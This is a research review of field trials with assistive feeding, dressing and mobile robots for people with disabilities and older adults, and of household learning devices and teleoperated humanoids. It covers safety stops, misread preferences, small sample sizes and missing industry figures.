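Participants in the tolerance experiments could walk away from a faulty robot. A person with quadriplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) can't do this or push the robot's arm aside, and may be unable to speak with food in their mouth. A feeding or dressing robot also has to touch the person it helps, so a minimum distance can't protect them. Field trials test whether people in this position can instruct and stop a robot with the movements they still have.

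### Six meals outside the laboratory

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues tested a robot arm that feeds people with a fork. The user controls it through a web app on their own phone or tablet. They tap a piece of food on the camera image, and the robot skewers it and brings it to their mouth when they tell it to.

Five participants and one disabled member of the research team (user 6 in the table) each ate a meal of their choice in an office, a conference room or a campus cafeteria. "Problems" covers everything that went wrong except missed bites, such as a lost network connection or an unwanted pop-up on the phone.

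| User and control method | Bites eaten | Median time per bite | Successful pick-ups | Problems the user solved | Times researchers stepped in | Usability grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, voice | 15 | 2 min 26 s | 79% | 8 | 1 | D |
| 2, stylus | 24 | 1 min 10 s | 65% | 2 | 10 | C |
| 3, stylus | 31 | 1 min | 69% | 7 | 7 | F |
| 4, touch | 30 | 1 min 10 s | 88% | 22 | 3 | A+ |
| 5, touch | 23 | 1 min 15 s | 79% | 5 | 1 | B+ |
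| 6, mouth joystick | 14 | 1 min 41 s | 78% | 3 | 2 | A |

The researchers considered a pick-up rate of about 80% good enough for practical use, and four of the six meals came close to or exceeded it. Results depended heavily on the food. For user 3, the robot picked up sandwich pieces in 16 of 17 attempts but strawberries in only 4 of 17, because they slid off the fork or rolled away. Once the food was on the fork, the robot brought it within reach every time for five users and 94% of the time for user 1.

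These meals were slow compared with the 18 to 30 seconds per bite that people without disabilities take. Four of the five participants ranked speed as the most important thing to improve. User 1 had a slower version of the robot, but his control method delayed him more than the motors did. He couldn't give voice commands while he was chewing or anyone was talking, so the fork often stayed in front of him until the conversation paused.

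Users solved 47 of the 71 problems themselves. User 4 had by far the most problems and still gave the highest grade, perhaps because most of them were pop-ups he could close. User 3, who gave the lowest grade, could already feed himself with a custom fork holder, so he gained little from the robot.

### Stopping the robot during a meal

Each user could pause the robot in the app or press an emergency button within reach. The robot also aborted any movement towards the face if the force on the fork exceeded 1 newton. A separate program checked the sensors and the button 60 times a second, and the robot stopped if it went half a second without an all-clear from that program. At its usual approach speed of 0.12 m/s, the fork could travel 6 cm in that half second, so the force limit was still necessary.

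People pressed the emergency button three times during the six meals. User 6 pressed it when the arm made a large, unexpected swing on its way to the food, and the robot stopped at once. During user 3's meal, a researcher pressed it during a similar swing, but the press didn't register and a colleague had to shut down the software. User 5 pressed it by accident, and the robot couldn't continue until researchers restarted the code, which a person eating alone might have had no way to do.

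The researchers replaced the button's worn adapter and made the software reject plans with large swings. The second change is probably more valuable because users should need the button less often to stop the robot.

User 6's everyday control, a mouth joystick, was unsafe and awkward to use while eating. To click, he had to suck air through its straw, which is a choking hazard while chewing. To send the robot away after a bite, he first had to move his head around the fork to reach the joystick. A stop control for a feeding robot has to work while the user's mouth is full and the fork is in front of their face.

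Hardware can provide some protection without the user having to act. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding utensil with a deliberate weak point. If the force becomes too great while the fork is in someone's mouth, the utensil breaks and leaves only the soft silicone tip behind.

### Ten meals in one home

User 6 then used Nanavati and colleagues' feeding robot at home for five days. The University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) identifies him as Jonathan Ko. He ate two meals a day with the robot, in his wheelchair on three days and in bed on two. In five of the ten meals, the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites without his help, and in six it delivered at least 80%. For the rest, he combined its automatic movements with remote control through the app.

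Ko began every meal by adjusting the positions where the arm pauses: above the plate, at rest, and in front of his face. He tried several resting positions until the arm cleared his computer. Reflections from his forehead interfered with face detection, so a caregiver put a cap on him. The detection was still unreliable in some light, and he didn't want the robot approaching his eyes on its own. He found a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork to his mouth, so he could move it there himself by pressing one button.

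He also wanted the fork to approach from below his eyeline, but no setting achieved this. He had stated this preference clearly, so better inference would not have helped, and the robot needed a new way of moving.

The robot's usefulness depended on the setting. It worked well for dinner during a film, dinner with a caregiver, and a meal while a caregiver did the laundry. It did not work well for breakfast and a snack while Ko was working, because he types by dictation, which he can't do while chewing, and he had to look at the robot instead of his screen.

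The trial itself also affected these results. Ko said that without the researchers there, he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and taken another, without feeling guilty about keeping anyone waiting. A robot that learned his eating pace from that week would have learned a pace he kept partly out of politeness. It would also have underestimated how much he likes ramen, which was too difficult for the robot to pick up.

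### How much people want the robot to decide

Jenamani and colleagues showed videos of feeding scenarios to 21 people who need help with eating, and collected 46 types of request. Some people wanted opposite things. One wanted the arm to move as fast as possible until it neared their head, while another had to eat slowly because of a breathing tube in their neck. When eating with others, one person wanted the robot to choose each bite. Another said pressing a switch and waiting for something to happen made them feel they had lost control.

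One person can also want different amounts of automation for different parts of the job. Ko used the detailed controls for the arm's positions, but when the researchers showed him how the robot represents obstacles, he told them to "totally automate that".

FEAST lets users change the robot's behaviour by asking. A large language model turns each request into changes to a behaviour tree, which sets out the robot's steps and the conditions for each. The model can change settings only within fixed ranges and can add only three kinds of step: pausing, waiting for a gesture and moving the arm back. A misunderstood request can therefore disrupt a meal but shouldn't cause an untested movement near someone's face. By the researchers' count, the system can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' robot.

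Two disabled co-authors of the study each ate three meals at home with FEAST: one while concentrating on the food, one in front of the television and one with a companion. One of the six meals was a protein shake. In the other five, the robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it in 70 of 76. Across all six, researchers stepped in 18 times, often because of a damaged marker on the mug or a network fault, and answered 20 questions. Both users felt they had more control than with their human caregivers.

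The two users' preferences in company depended on where their companion sat. One user's companion sat to the right, directly across from the robot, so the user asked the arm to move back after every bite. The other user's companion sat on the far side of the table, and that user sometimes forgot the robot was there. A robot that stored the first request as "move back when there is company" would have learned the wrong condition.

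Eating with others can also change when people want the next bite. *WAFFLE* (2025) tested three ways of timing bites with 15 people, who judged whether each was appropriate. The wearable sensors in the last row let the robot wait until chewing subsides.

| The robot offers a bite | Appropriate when eating alone | Appropriate in company |
|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| When the person opens their mouth | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
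| When wearable sensors suggest readiness | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The open-mouth signal suited everyone who ate alone, but people also open their mouths to talk. Fixed intervals may have seemed better in company because conversation filled the wait. The results in company differed by only two people, too few to show which method is best there. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that a robot at a shared meal has to respond to the conversation and the group as well as the person it is feeding.

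### Mobile arms in the home

A robot arm on a wheeled base can help with more than meals, but the user may have very few movements to control it with. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports on 12 days with a 39-year-old man whose quadriplegia is clinically complete, in both movement and sensation. He wore sleeves that detected faint electrical activity in his forearm muscles when he tried to move his wrists. Software turned these signals into commands for a Stretch 3, a light wheeled robot with one arm.

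The researchers began with five gestures per hand. The software often confused the gestures of the user's right hand, with a precision of about 77%, so they cut that hand's set to three. Accuracy then reached 98%.

When the system has low confidence in a gesture, it sensibly defaults to treating the hand as resting and sends no movement command. It also waits until at least 6 of 11 consecutive readings agree. Together with averaging, this cut the rate of false commands from the right hand from 8.3% to 0.5%, but added a delay of roughly a quarter to half a second.

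He did 11 kinds of task, including drinking, wiping his face and photographing his aquarium. The tasks took between 2 and 12.5 minutes. Drinking from a cup became about 33 seconds faster each day. The robot could automatically line itself up with an object he named, which made his times more consistent. But it once mistook a two-coloured cup for its lid, which helped make that attempt over a minute slower than steering by hand. He learned to use phrases that suited the robot, such as "cup with lid", although the robot should have adapted to his wording.

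The wheeled base slowed automatically near obstacles, but no software checked the arm and wrist for collisions. Safety depended on the robot's low weight and built-in protections, the man watching the camera images, and a researcher nearby who could stop the robot. The trial therefore shows that he could do these tasks, but not that he could safely do them alone.

Several other home trials involved one man, Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and can't speak after a stroke. *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) reports that he used a robot for 22.5 hours over seven days in 2016, with a head tracker and a single mouse button. He also fed himself at home with the system in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), and spent seven days in August 2023 testing the wearable controls in *Independence in the Home* (2023). These trials show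 how much a person can do with a few small movements. But Evans and Jane, his wife and caregiver, helped design the 2016 system, so his results are weak evidence of how a beginner would manage. Yang and colleagues' user had never controlled such a robot before, so his progress is better evidence.

### Dressing and reports of pain

A dressing robot can hurt someone by pulling cloth that has caught on an elbow. In *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2017), a robot pulled a hospital gown onto people's arms and stopped if the force exceeded 10 newtons. *Force-Constrained Visual Policy* (2023) used 264 dressings of 11 people to train a model that predicts force, then tested the system on 10 others. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) extended the tests to people who move their arms while being dressed, and asked them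 whether the force was appropriate and the process comfortable.

All three systems measured force at the robot's end of the garment. That shows how hard the robot is pulling but not where the cloth is pressing on the skin, so the user's own reports are important.

*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that responds to reports of discomfort through a chatbot. In one trial, the force peaked briefly at 5 newtons as the robot moved the garment towards the user's left elbow, and the user then reported discomfort. The robot paused, talked to the user and continued more slowly. The user asked it to slow down further, and it did so until it reached its minimum speed. It then told the user this and abandoned the task.

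The robot was right to give up by default, but slowing down may have been the wrong remedy. The force stayed about the same at lower speeds, so a tight sleeve would have pressed on the elbow for longer. The robot could have asked the person where it hurt and moved the sleeve back a little.

This method also requires the user to be able to feel and report pain. The user in Yang and colleagues' study has no clinically detectable sensation below his injury, so a caught sleeve could injure him without his noticing. For someone like him, the robot needs a low force limit and a caregiver needs to check his skin.

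### Trials with older people

Robots for older people usually do less physical work, and some trials are longer. Bajones, Fischinger and colleagues, in *Results of Field Trials with a Mobile Service Robot for Older Adults*, report on trials in 16 private households of Hobbit, a robot intended to help people live independently for longer. Hobbit spent three weeks in each of seven project households, where the residents' average age was 79. Bajones (2023), in *Enabling Long term Human Robot Interaction*, concludes that service robots still need to adapt better to individual users in real homes.

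A robot's novelty can fade and its parts can fail within three weeks. *Methodologies Used to Study the Feasibility, Usability, Efficacy, and Effectiveness*, a review of research on social robots for older people, found mostly positive results. But technical faults or fragile robots reduced usability in two of the twelve studies that assessed it, and people's enjoyment fell over time in another study. In three studies of Hobbit or a small humanoid called Nao, participants who were asked about cost thought the robots unaffordable and doubted that they would buy one. Households might therefore give up a robot because of its price or faults, even if it had learned their preferences well.

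*When a notification at the right time is not enough* describes a test in which a large robot called Care-O-bot reminded 10 people over 60 to drink, went with them to the kitchen and carried the drink back. The participants found the robot's behaviour appropriate but asked for more complex tasks.

### When caregivers speak for the user

A care robot often takes instructions from several people. *When a notification at the right time is not enough* describes a mobile robot whose reminders about medicines and phone calls could come from a doctor, a caregiver or the user. The robot repeated each reminder until the user acknowledged it. An acknowledgement shows only that the user noticed the reminder, so a robot that treated it as approval could record a caregiver's timetable as the user's own preference. The robot should store who set each reminder and ask the user separately whether the time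 suits them.

Caregivers can also decide whether anyone uses the robot. One of Ko's caregivers said they have to feed him themselves when he is in a rush because there is no time to set up the robot. Another thought the robot was too limited for his diet and tastes, and a third expected to get better at preparing food it could pick up. Ko said it would be reasonable for them to refuse if setup took too long. A manufacturer that saw only the robot's usage log could mistake the caregivers' lack of time for the user's loss of interest.

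Care staff may have different views from the people they look after. In the review of social robots, nearly all studies of acceptability were positive, but one reported mixed acceptance among care staff. That is a reason to record residents' and staff members' opinions separately, since an average could hide a disagreement.

Researchers sometimes rely on professionals' judgement too. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) uses language models to turn comments from people with paralysis into rules for a robot's speed, distance and notifications. Occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to the users' preferences. Jenamani and colleagues had a therapist invent 10 scenarios and personalise FEAST for each, and the therapist preferred the personalised version every time. Although therapists are well placed to spot a dangerous setting, only the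 user can confirm that the robot has understood what they want.

### How the robots misread people

Some preferences depended on the situation or the food. FEAST starts the next bite if the user doesn't respond before a timer runs out, so it treats no response as a yes. One user set the timer to 100 seconds for a meal with a companion, but found this too short and spent the conversation watching the countdown. The user hadn't responded because they were talking, and would choose a much longer delay next time. The same user wanted plenty of ranch dressing on potato wedges but less on chicken, and had to keep changing the dipping setting between bites because FEAST had only one.

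The robot can also mistake an ordinary movement for a signal. FEAST used a nod as the signal that the user had finished drinking. When one user leaned forward to sip, their head moved down, and the robot took the drink away too soon. The user replaced the nod with a button. A robot learning only from these short sips might have inferred that this person wasn't thirsty.

Speech meant for someone else caused a similar error in Nanavati and colleagues' study. User 1 said a number in conversation, and his phone treated it as a command to press a button. This only opened a video view, but it could have moved the arm if a different button had been on the screen.

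In another case, the robot applied an instruction too broadly. A FEAST user asked to confirm the end of a sip with a button, and the language model made the same change for the fork and the mouth wiper. The user found the error because the system summarised what it had changed. The user then asked several questions and gave a separate instruction for each tool. A language model writes the summary, so it can also be wrong.

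An old permission can override a newer command. User 1 had ticked a box that let the robot approach whenever it detected his face. After one bite, he pressed "back" by mistake and the arm moved away, but because the box was still ticked, the arm immediately returned to his face. The researchers fixed this during the study. Any command that sends a robot away from someone's face should cancel earlier permission to approach.

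Fatigue from one method of collecting preferences can affect how people rate the next. Shankar and colleagues asked 10 adults with paralysis to give their preferences in three ways after watching videos of a robot in a kitchen. A questionnaire took about four minutes, and spoken or typed comments took about six. The third method required 153 choices between pairs of robot behaviours, but people finished only about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. One person who went straight from the comparisons to the comments rated the comments as much more frustrating and effortful, which the researchers attribute to exhaustion from the previous task.

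Tiredness can also affect the signals themselves. Yang and colleagues' user appeared to miss several cues for gestures after a night without sleep. A robot that retrained on that day's data could have learned that his attempts to move meant "rest". A robot should let a tired user postpone teaching, and if the user teaches it anyway, it should check any preference it learned that day before keeping it.

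### What one to twenty users can show

One person is enough to prove that a problem exists. For example, if one user's drink moves away too soon, that shows the robot can mistake a lean for a nod, which is sufficient reason to fix it. Small trials are much worse at showing that a problem is absent, because they may include nobody affected by it. The table gives the chance of this happening in a trial that recruits users at random.

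| Users in the trial | Problem affects half of users | Problem affects one user in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% |
| 6 | 2% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 12% |

The participants in these trials were not a random sample. Shankar and colleagues' participants needed a high-school diploma or equivalent, had nearly perfect scores for communication and thinking, and were comfortable with technology. The people who used the feeding robots at home had helped develop them. Evans took part in at least three of the home trials, so adding up the users in each would count him more than once. The results may not apply to someone with dementia, or to someone who dislikes the technology and has no engineer to help.

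Even counting bites instead of people, the sample is too small to rule out frequent injuries. The six users in Nanavati and colleagues' first study ate 137 bites. Even if none of them caused an injury and each was an independent test, the true injury rate could be as high as 2.2% per bite, at 95% confidence. For someone who takes 75 bites a day, that would be more than one injury a day. The force limits probably make the real risk far lower, but the evidence for that comes from the design and hardware tests rather than the study.

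Larger trials are hard to run. *The Effects of a Humanoid Socially Assistive Robot Versus Tablet Training* notes that home-care studies with such robots often include no more than ten older people, partly because people and objects in a home keep moving. Longer trials may be just as important, because a five-day trial can't show how a learning robot would adapt as a user's illness progresses, or what the user would do when the robot broke down. One person in Jenamani and colleagues' interviews had used simple mechanical feeders for over 20 years, until the second one stopped working.

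## Experience with robots and learning devices sold to households

People who buy a learning device live with it for months or years, without researchers present. The Nest thermostat was one of the first mass-market learning devices for the home. It went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40, and it built a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes its owners made. Its mistakes could make people uncomfortable and waste energy, but unlike a robot that handles objects, it couldn't throw away their belongings.

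### A thermostat that mistook exceptions for habits

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households, ten of which also kept a diary for three weeks. The Nest thermostat took about a week to produce its first schedule and then kept revising it. It had little evidence to learn from in that first week. Yoky Matsuoka of Nest told an MIT Technology Review conference that owners touched the thermostat an average of 1.6 times a day, or about 11 times a week, and some of those touches may have been only to check the temperature.

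The Nest thermostat recorded how people turned the dial but not why. One owner turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked hot weather, and the thermostat began to do the same every day. In February 2012 he had said that it seemed to understand what he found comfortable, but by August he was thinking of removing it and told the researchers, "I can't train it to make different assumptions."

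A longer visit would make this error worse. If a guest stays for five days and the owner lowers the temperature each evening, the device gets five matching corrections. These would normally be strong evidence of a lasting preference, but all five have the same cause, which ends when the guest leaves. Nest did not publish its algorithm, so nobody outside the company could say how much weight it gave each change.

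Nine participants said the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours. Eight said the learning didn't work well. Owners in both groups edited the schedule by hand. One owner's schedule was "all over the map" after he spent a week playing with the dial, so he erased it and limited himself to three changes a day to give the thermostat less to misread. Another wrote his own schedule because he thought the rest of his family set the temperature too high or too low and didn't want the Nest to learn from them.

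The Nest also had a motion sensor, and after about two hours without movement it treated the house as empty. One man was working at home when the temperature reached about 80°F (27°C). He turned this feature off, but still walked past the thermostat every hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later, he found the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. In four of the ten homes with diaries, the feature failed to detect that people had left and wasted energy.

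Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging", in which the device learns from ordinary use but the owner can mark a change as one it should forget. They noted that people don't always know at the time that a change is an exception, and that it isn't clear when to ask them later. A home robot could avoid some of this difficulty by treating each correction as temporary until it recurs in a second week. The robot would then not keep changes made for a guest who stays from Monday to Friday. However, the household would have to repeat a lasting change for a week or so before the robot adopted it. That delay is acceptable for mugs but not for a food allergy.

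Participants paid less attention to the schedule once they had settled on one. Owners would probably pay less attention to a robot over time too, so it can't rely on them to notice if it learns something wrong in its sixth month. The participants were also a favourable group, since most were affluent, technically skilled men who had chosen to buy the device.

Despite these problems, most participants preferred the product to their old thermostat, mainly because it was easier to control. *A Look Inside the Eye on the Wall*, a report on a metered trial in Washington State from 2013 to 2015, found significant energy savings in the average home but wide variation between homes. A manufacturer that looked only at the average would miss individual cases such as that of the man whose daughter had gone home.

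### Changing the home to suit a robot vacuum

A robot vacuum has much less to learn about people, and its owners do much of the adapting. They pick up socks, tuck cables behind furniture and put chairs on the table before it starts. The robot's log records the completed run but not this preparation, so a manufacturer that judged the robot by its log would conclude that it copes well with cluttered rooms, even though it may never have cleaned one.

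Many vacuums let the owner draw a no-go zone on a map in a phone app. The owner can do this before the first run, and the robot doesn't have to infer the preference. The instruction works well because it can only mean "keep out," but it doesn't include the reason. If an owner draws a zone around the dog's water bowl and later moves the bowl, the robot will keep avoiding the old spot and drive into the bowl. A floor zone also gives less protection against a robot with an arm, because a humanoid standing 10 cm outside the zone could reach over it and knock a vase off a shelf.

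Robot vacuums are light, low and slow, but people have still had accidents with them. In 2015, The Guardian reported that a robot vacuum in South Korea had sucked in the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor, and that paramedics had to free her. A year later, an owner in Arkansas said his vacuum had run over a puppy's mess at night and spread it through the house. The manufacturer, iRobot, told The Guardian that it saw this a lot. Both accidents happened because the robot, while cleaning as designed, failed to recognise something on the floor.

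### Where owners want a robot to park

Amazon's Astro, a wheeled home robot about half a metre wide, is meant to wait near people instead of returning to its dock. If it parks in a bad spot, it could trip someone or block a door. In *Don’t Park There! Learning Socially-Appropriate Robot Parking Spots in the Home*, Bryant, Sadhwani and colleagues (2026) studied where its users wanted it to wait.

The participants were 84 employees of a technology company who had lived with an Astro for at least two weeks. Seventy were paid testers and 14 were unpaid volunteers. Each marked good and bad parking areas on a floor plan of their own home, with at least one good area in each room where possible. The researchers divided the accessible floor into candidate spots 25 cm apart, which gave 47,618 spots in 728 rooms or other regions. Participants marked 42.1% of the spots as bad and 22.9% as good, and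 left 35.0% unmarked, which counted as neutral.

An earlier method estimated where people would walk and kept the robot out of their way. It allowed the robot in a spot if a person had room to pass, but people rejected many of these spots. They didn't want the robot in hallways, even wide ones, or in broad openings between rooms. They also rejected some nooks, tight corners and bathrooms where the robot wouldn't have blocked anyone's path.

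Bryant and colleagues trained a neural network on the marked floor plans instead. For each spot, the network received a map of the surrounding walls, furniture and open floor, and estimated the probability that a user would call the spot bad, neutral or good. The system then combined the three into one score:

score = 0 × P(bad) + ½ × P(neutral) + 1 × P(good)

The network performed best with a square of floor 3.2 metres wide. Squares under 0.8 metres left out too much of the room, and a 6.4-metre square included parts of the home irrelevant to the spot.

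The researchers checked how the user had marked the highest-scoring spot in each region, to test the choices that a user would notice. The learned model averaged 0.565 on this measure. A perfect choice in every region would have averaged only about 0.65, because some regions had no spot that the user considered good. The model was significantly better than the walking-path rule, though the difference was small. It had a larger advantage in predicting ratings across the whole floor, and none in deciding whether a region had any acceptable spot.

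Users also labelled doors, stairs, appliances and cabinets on 46 of the maps. Adding these labels raised the average to 0.583, which was not a significant improvement. Doors were the most useful and most common of the four.

The network in the study learned one set of preferences for everybody, so the results show how well a factory default can work. It could not satisfy both of the owners the researchers quote. One wanted the robot to stay near a wall, where nobody would trip over it. The other wanted it visible when people were around and didn't mind it in the middle of the room, as long as there was space to walk past.

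The score does not show this kind of disagreement. It is 0.5 when the network assigns a probability of 100% to users being neutral about a spot, and also when the network predicts that half of them will love the spot and half will hate it. A robot can safely park in the first spot without asking but should ask about the second. The network already produces the three separate probabilities, so the robot could use them to decide when to ask.

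A new owner could also mark a floor plan during setup, as the participants did, with the learned scores filled in as a first guess. But some spots should stay off limits to the robot whatever the owner marks. A resident who likes to see the robot may be happy to have it at the top of the stairs, where a visitor could fall over it in the dark.

The researchers tested predictions against marks on a map, not against complaints or falls in daily use. Their maps also didn't show where people were, so the system would choose the same place in an empty room as in a crowded one. All the users worked for a technology company and had the same model of robot. A taller or heavier robot might be less welcome in the middle of the room.

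### Humanoids for sale and for hire

Humanoids with arms have reached far fewer homes. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids of all kinds were installed worldwide in 2025. Zhou put the number actually working in the low thousands and said people had bought most of the others for entertainment. These figures are one founder's estimate and cover factories as well as homes.

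The best-known humanoid for the home is 1X's NEO. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch statement, offered it for $20,000, with the first deliveries in 2026, or later for $499 a month. The owner gives the robot a list of chores and a time to do them. If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely, and the robot is supposed to learn from the session. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) adds that owners can set no-go zones and that the robot can blur people's faces.

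NEO has a soft body and weighs 30 kg, the mass used in the earlier fall calculation. The company says the robot can lift 68 kg and carry 25 kg. Because it is that strong, it relies on its controllers to keep its force low near people. The launch statement does not name any chore that the robot or its operators must refuse. A useful list would include handling hot liquids, knives and medicines, and lifting people, since even an expert remote operator could injure somebody with one error in these tasks.

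In autumn 2026, 1X's NEO still depended on human operators. In July, Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026) reported that the robot was due to reach American homes at the end of the year and that operators would steer it at first. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described it as on sale but controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset. These reports establish that 1X was selling the robot, but not whether any paying customers had received one by early December, or how many.

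Tau Robotics provides better evidence of humanoids doing paid housework. Its robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash. The company rents them out in San Francisco for $30 an hour, at first only to selected applicants, according to ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026). CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August that each robot cost $50,000 to make and that the pilot was open to 1,000 households, though that figure is the size of the programme rather than a count of homes cleaned.

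Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that Tau usually sends two robots to each home, and that each is controlled by its own remote operator at a central location, with some help from AI. If the $30 covers both robots, the company earns $15 per hour of an operator's time, before paying for the robots or the minivan that brings them. Tau may therefore value the recordings as much as the fee. The service shows that people will let a humanoid clean their kitchen, but it doesn't show that the humanoid could learn how they want it cleaned.

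The Chinese company GigaAI unveiled the SeeLight S1, a robot with arms on a wheeled base, in May 2026. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that the first 100 robots had entered household testing. But the demonstration took place in a model apartment of about 150 square metres, and a GigaAI executive said that trials would open to real households, including some with children or elderly residents, in the third quarter of 2026.

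In an apartment where nobody lives, one SeeLight robot heated and served breakfast in under eight minutes, while another folded clothes from the dryer. They had learned these chores there in less than a month. Holding the trial period in an unoccupied home is a good way to protect people while a robot gains skill, but it can't teach the robot any particular family's preferences.

The same article summarises customers' experiences with robot housekeeping services in general. Tidying four books could take over five minutes and folding one garment over ten, and a robot sometimes spilled water when it tried to grasp a mug. These complaints all concern skill, perhaps because the robots rarely got a household's preferences wrong, or because people overlooked such errors, as in the thermos experiment.

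### Most of a year with a humanoid in Vienna

The fullest personal account comes from Emily Kate Genatowski, a historian and doctoral candidate at the University of Vienna who wanted to find problems. She shared her flat with a Unitree G1, a humanoid that she named Tova. In her TED talk, *My Year Living with a Robot*, she says that she had spent "the greater part of this past year" with it. She wondered beforehand how it would cope with a house full of delicate antiques.

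*Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) summarises a talk about a woman's year living with a humanoid robot and reports that the robot broke several cups and vases and all of her wine glasses. The robot could detect obstacles, but it also gestured. A resident would expect a robot to be careful while carrying a glass, but may not think about its arms swinging during conversation. A safety filter should therefore check gestures as strictly as chores, and the robot could keep its arms still whenever something breakable is within reach.

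When Genatowski tried to add the robot to her insurance policy, the insurer thought she was making a prank call. Without cover, a household pays more for every breakage, including the small ones that a robot might otherwise learn from. Genatowski also learned not to take the robot to places such as schools or homes with small children.

One household can't show how often these problems happen, and Genatowski's purpose also affects what she reports. Rudolphina's *Presenting… Emily Genatowski* (2026), a profile in the university's magazine, describes the arrangement as an experiment to expose gaps in law, insurance and infrastructure. The Recursive's *What Really Happens When You Live With a Humanoid Robot?* notes that she founded a start-up concerned with liability for robots, so she has a commercial interest in the insurance problem. Although the glasses did break, this interest is a reason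 to look for other cases.

In a viral 22-second video, another G1 mishandled a frying pan, spilled food across the kitchen floor and slipped (Ngo, 2025, *China’s humanoid robot goes viral after cooking attempt ends in disaster*). People share clips like this because they are funny, so the video is even weaker evidence of how often such robots fail.

### What a remote operator can replace

Remote operation seems to avoid the unsafe trial period. A person chooses the robot's movements, so it never has to try random ones. An operator can recognise a crawling baby or a child's drawing without any training on that household, and can stop to ask about it. Each session also produces demonstrations in the family's own kitchen, with their own mugs, which no simulator can supply.

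However, an operator knows no more about the family's preferences than a new cleaner does. If an operator mistakes a steel thermos for rubbish and puts it in the bin, a robot that learns from the recording will treat a stranger's guess as a demonstration by the household. An operator's habits could also spread to other homes. Someone who always puts mugs in the top cupboard may do so in 50 homes, and the company's next model could then do the same by default in every home.

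A robot that learns from an operator's recordings could mistake the operator's choices for the residents' preferences. A company could prevent this by labelling each recording with the person who produced it. The robot could learn how to grip a mug from an operator but should learn where to put the mug only from the residents. At the end of a session, the robot could show the residents a short list of the operator's choices and ask which were right.

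Operators will also make physical errors. If video and commands take 0.2 seconds to travel back and forth and the operator needs 0.3 seconds to react, a robot hand moving at 0.4 m/s will travel 20 cm before it responds to what the operator sees. The connection may also drop while the robot is holding hot coffee. Force limits and safe stopping therefore have to run on the robot itself, as they would if a learned policy were in control. Operators' error rates may be low, but without published figures a household can't compare them with a cleaner's.

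The loss of privacy is harder to avoid, because an operator can't clean a room without seeing it. Mielnik notes that the plan for NEO has raised doubts about privacy. Scheduled sessions help, since the owner knows when somebody may be watching. A no-go zone keeps the robot out of a bedroom, but its camera may still see in through an open door. Blurring hides faces but not a letter on the table, a box of medicine or the fact that a child is home alone. Visitors and children may not have agreed to be watched.

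Blurring faces can also make the robot less safe. In the study of the coffee robot, a grimace was one of the more reliable signs of an error, and an operator who sees only a blurred face will miss it. A better compromise might be for the robot itself to detect signs of pain or alarm and warn the operator without sending the picture.

Households that rely on operators depend on the company for chores as well as repairs. If 1X raised the price of its experts or stopped offering them, owners could lose help with every chore the robot had not yet learned. A scheduled expert also can't help with urgent jobs, such as clearing up a glass that has just broken. The need for experts should fall as the robot learns, but owners can't check this unless the company reports how much of the work the robot does alone.

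A family that has watched a skilled operator load the dishwasher through the robot for three months will have learned to trust the machine, and may leave the room when the company hands control to the robot's own, less reliable policy. The robot should therefore always show who is in control, for example with a coloured light, and residents should be able to refuse the handover for particular chores.

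The trial period therefore comes later, when the policy first acts without an operator. The company can make that step safer by first running the policy in the background while the operator works. The policy generates movements that the robot doesn't carry out, and the company counts the dangerous ones. At 20 chores a week, one home would need almost three years to provide the roughly 3,000 trials without a dangerous movement that support a failure rate below one in 1,000. A hundred homes could provide them in under two weeks. But this pooled test would be much better at finding unsafe movements than misread preferences, because it compares the policy with an operator who may have misread them too.

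### What companies do not publish

1X's launch statement calls NEO the safest humanoid on Earth. It gives the robot's weight, strength and noise level, but no figures for errors, injuries or interventions. Neither Tau nor GigaAI appears to have published such figures for homes. Without them, a buyer can't tell how often a robot needs help.

The number of interventions per hour would be the most useful single figure, provided that the company counts only the hours when no operator is controlling the robot. Suppose robots work in homes for 100 hours, operators control them for 90 of those, and people have to step in ten times during the other ten hours. The company could truthfully report one intervention every ten hours, but a household that used the robot without an operator would see one every hour.

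A claim of no injuries also needs to state how many hours the robots worked. If Tau cleaned all 1,000 homes in its pilot once, for three hours each, and hurt nobody, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 1,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a family with a three-hour visit every week would expect an injury about every six years. Since operators controlled the robots, the figure would not apply to the same robots working alone.

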